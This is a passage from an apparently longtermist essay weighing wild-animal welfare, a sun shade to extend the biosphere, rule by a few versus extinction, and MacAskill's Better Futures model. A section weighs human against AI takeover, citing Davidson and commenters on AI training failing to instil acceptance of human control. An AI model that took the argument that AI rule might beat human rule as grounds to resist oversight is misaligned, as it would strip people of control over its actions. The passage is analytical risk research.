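This arithmetic assumes that tadpoles, and even eggs, can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. Some of the young die before they have a working nervous system. Ng argued in 1995 that evolution would tend to make suffering exceed enjoyment, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model and withdrew that conclusion. They didn't show that most wild animals have good lives. We don't know whether suffering exceeds enjoyment overall, and the answer depends heavily on how much the smallest animals feel.

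People who care about animals and people who care about ecosystems can therefore want opposite things. Jebari and Sandberg cite Horta's example of conservationists introducing predators so that plant-eaters live in an "ecology of fear". This may benefit the ecosystem, but only by frightening and killing the animals in it.

Even someone who thinks wild animals' lives are bad on balance has reasons not to welcome a mostly destroyed biosphere. Animals would starve, burn or suffocate as it collapsed. The survivors might be mostly flies, rats and cockroaches, which have many young and short lives, while elephants and whales, whose young have much better prospects, disappeared. Farming could also add more suffering than the loss of wild animals removed. By 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals in factory farms, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).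 There might be very little animal suffering if solar panels and tanks for growing food covered the planet, but there could be more than there is now if feedlots and maize did.

Jebari and Sandberg accept that the objection, in its strongest form, would favour shortening the life of any biosphere with complex animals. They suggest a more moderate view, on which people have a duty to help animals in the wild. Helping them takes knowledge and technology that only a civilisation could have. The moderate view also leaves room to decide later that the animals were better off than we feared.

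### A billion more years of life

Jebari and Sandberg mainly argue that people who care only about nature should want industrial civilisation to survive, because no other species could protect the biosphere from the brightening sun. The sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years. Eventually there will be too little carbon dioxide for plants, or the planet will get so hot that the oceans evaporate. Published estimates of when this will happen range from 100 million to 5 billion years from now, and Jebari and Sandberg consider 1.2 billion a plausible median.

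A civilisation could delay the end of the biosphere with a shade between Earth and the sun. Sunlight will grow about 9.6% stronger over the next billion years, so the shade could start small and grow by about one square, 100 metres on each side, every year. Jebari and Sandberg say each square would weigh 15 kilograms, but their figure of 2 billion tonnes for a shade as big as the Earth implies about 150. People who could already work in space could easily manage either weight. Other proposals include moving Earth to a wider orbit and adjusting the gases in its air. Any of these might give the biosphere at least another billion years.

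One objection is that civilisation may destroy the biosphere first. Jebari and Sandberg reply that the two possibilities aren't symmetrical, because the biosphere will almost certainly die without help, and destroying all of it would take much more effort than protecting it. They admit that they can't prove protection is more likely, and that if destruction were more likely, an ecocentrist might have strong reasons to prefer that civilisation collapse permanently.

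Civilisation's expected effect on how long complex life lasts depends heavily on these chances. Suppose complex life would last a billion years without people, and a shade would add another billion. If civilisation has a 30% chance of building the shade and a 10% chance of ending complex life soon, it adds 200 million years on average. If the chances are reversed, it takes away 200 million years on average.

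Jebari told the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity* that the risk of people killing the whole biosphere is small, because no known technology could do it. This is reasonable for present-day industry but less reassuring for explosive industrial growth, whose waste heat could eventually cause Earth to lose its water.

The outcome discussed here falls between saving the biosphere and sterilising it. If people ruined most ecosystems, then left the land alone and built the shade, life might regain its variety in about ten million years, which is only 1% of the extra billion. Anyone who counted only years of flourishing life would accept that loss in exchange for the extra time, although Rolston would still mourn the particular species that had died out. But if the owners kept the continents permanently under panels and mines, the shade would protect little besides microbes and weeds. The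 argument also gives no reason to build over the continents now, because the shade won't be needed for hundreds of millions of years, and building it would take a far smaller civilisation than an industrial explosion would produce.

### Compared with extinction

For people alive at the time, a comfortable life under a few rulers would be far better than death, though a life of torture might be worse than death. Much would also depend on how the rulers gained power. If two billion of eight billion people starved during the transition, the death toll would be a quarter of the toll from extinction.

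Human extinction would probably be better for other species than this outcome, provided that whatever killed the humans spared everything else. An ecocentrist might therefore consider a pandemic that killed all humans less bad than this outcome. That ranking follows fairly directly from giving ecosystems enough weight, though most people would find it monstrous.

Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. Someone who counts only the harm to people who actually live can rank the outcome by its deaths and suffering, but someone who agrees with Parfit also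 has to ask how good the rest of history would be under the rulers.

Longtermists, who hold that the far future matters enormously, think the long-term effects matter far more than the immediate ones. If the population stayed at eight billion and each person lived 80 years, about 100 million people would be born every year. Over the next billion years that makes $10^{17}$ people, roughly 12 million for each person alive today, and civilisations in space might be much larger. If all those lives count equally, harm that ends within a few centuries is tiny by comparison, however terrible it is for those who suffer it. If the rulers kept control permanently, how bad the outcome was would depend almost entirely on what they valued.

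A permanent regime could be worse than extinction even if it tortured no one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Rulers who claimed every reachable star and filled the space with monuments would keep out aliens who might have used it better.

### Whose values would shape the future

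MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts numbers on the losses short of catastrophe that Maxipok ignores. He and his colleagues approximate the expected value of the future as

$$EV \approx S \times F$$

where $S$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future nearly worthless, and $F$ is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a fraction of the best that is feasible. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for $S$ and 10% for $F$, which give 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as ending the risk of catastrophe altogether.

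The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought calculates that it falls to 1.9 if $S$ is 65% and $F$ is 50%, and rises to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill says his main doubt is whether anyone can do much to improve $F$. He argues that preventing a pandemic may need only better equipment, while improving the values that guide civilisation means persuading people who may not want to listen. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a sympathetic critique, describes the central argument as surprisingly robust but criticises the series for speculating too much about how the future will go.

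Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, explains in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be wildly better than the world today. A low value of $F$ therefore doesn't imply misery. Rulers who reduced $F$ from 10% to 7% would destroy 30% of the future's expected value, even if everybody under them lived better than anyone does now.

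*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* lists preventing autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI first among the ways to raise $F$. But some readers of the series thought a dictator might do rather well. With superintelligent advisers, a dictator could find out what makes a future valuable, and with almost unlimited wealth they could satisfy every selfish wish and still have nearly everything left to spend on others.

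Forethought is sceptical of this. A dictator with access to moral advice may not ask for it, or may choose advisers who never question the dictator's religion or ideology. Selfish wishes may also have no natural limit, since somebody could always want another galaxy or another shrine. Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend on themselves. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return.

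Spreading power more widely helps because people with different values can trade. Forethought imagines that most people want an ordinary utopia, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works only if somebody with the right values has something to trade. If each powerful person has an independent 1% chance of having those values, the chance that at least one does is 1% under a single dictator and 63% when 100 people share power. But powerful people can also threaten each other, and might use a lot of their resources to create things that their rivals hate.

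On the longtermist view, the loss of Earth's forests matters mostly as evidence about the rulers. Suppose they are equally likely to be decent or indifferent. Decent rulers would have a 10% chance of destroying most of the biosphere, and indifferent ones an 80% chance. If they do destroy it, the chance that they are decent falls to 11%. But a race between rivals could force even decent people to build over the land. If the race raised the chances of destruction to 60% for decent rulers and 90% for indifferent ones, the chance that they are decent would fall only to 40%. Destroying the biosphere is therefore much stronger evidence of indifference if the rulers had no rivals left when they did it.

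### A human or an AI in charge

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that rule by a few humans would be worse than rule by AI, contrary to what people often assume. He calls the piece a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers reward AI models for being kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely than any society monitors its members. He also thought that the AI models of January 2025 lived up to human moral standards better than most humans did.

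The right comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power. Some of the worst people would be overrepresented among those humans. Suppose one person in 100 is malevolent, and that, given the chance, 50% of malevolent people and 1% of everyone else would take over the world. About a third of those who took over would then be malevolent. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely for AI.

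An AI takeover would also show that training had failed. Davidson thinks the main failure would be in making the AI accept human control, and that developers might still have given it fairly good values. But he worries that the worst AI systems could be very bad, because people know much less about what future AI systems will want than about what humans want. He also worries that developers may train AI systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success and efficiency, in which case the systems might use most of the future for things of no value to anyone.

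One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that neural networks often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and sees no reason why those goals should make sense to humans. The commenter also thinks an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because humans mostly want things from other humans, whether love or fear, that dead people can't provide. Things might also improve while people are alive.

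Another commenter replies that no human has ever held such power, so we can't know how one would use it. Past tyrants needed other people's cooperation. A new Hitler with machines to do everything might kill more than 95% of humanity and keep AI companions who were funnier and more loyal than any human. This is possible, but a ruler who wants human subjects seems at least as likely. The chance of later improvement also matters a lot, unless the regime is permanent.

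There is little evidence on whether a human takeover or an AI takeover would be worse. A human takeover seems worse if the main fear is deliberate cruelty, and an AI takeover seems worse if it is extinction. The comparison still matters in practice because training AI to obey people makes an AI takeover less likely but also makes AI more useful to an aspiring dictator.

### Which risk to work on

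The less severe outcome can deserve more attention if it is likelier. Suppose rule by a few people has a 20% chance of happening and would lose 30% of the future's value, while extinction has a 5% chance and would lose all of it. The expected losses are 6% and 5%. The value of working on either risk is

$$p \times L \times r$$

where $p$ is its probability, $L$ is the share of value it would destroy and $r$ is the fraction of the risk that a given effort removes. The table starts with $r$ at 10% for both and changes one input at a time.

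| Change to the inputs | Value saved by work on rule by a few | Value saved by work on extinction | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 0.50% | Rule by a few |
| Rule by a few loses only 20% | 0.40% | 0.50% | Extinction |
| The regime has an even chance of falling before it does lasting harm | 0.30% | 0.50% | Extinction |
| The effort removes only 5% of the risk of rule by a few | 0.30% | 0.50% | Extinction |
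| Extinction has only a 2% chance | 0.60% | 0.20% | Rule by a few |
| A world saved from extinction is worth half as much as other worlds | 0.60% | 0.25% | Rule by a few |

Given the other starting figures, rule by a few ranks first if it reduces the future's value by more than 25%. Nobody can estimate that reduction to within five percentage points, so the first two rows could almost as easily be in the opposite order.

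The last row reflects an argument that Forethought makes with more extreme numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a flourishing score of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a score of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, they have a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the expected score is 1.9% rather than 10%, the average for the two worlds. So if a civilisation barely avoids extinction, a few reckless people may well already control it.

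Giving weight to nature can also change which outcome ranks first. If someone thinks rule by a few would lose 23% of the future's value, extinction ranks slightly higher, at 0.50% to 0.46%. If they think losing most of the biosphere as well would remove another 5 percentage points, rule by a few over a ruined Earth ranks first, at 0.56%.

For somebody who cares only about people alive today, $L$ is the share of their lives' value that they would lose. In an extinction, they would still lose all of it. On a welfare view, they might lose only 5% under a kind owner, mostly because she might change her mind, and preventing her rule would score 0.10%, compared with 0.50% for preventing extinction. For a follower of Pettit who thought that living at her mercy removed 40% of a life's value, preventing her rule would score 0.80%.
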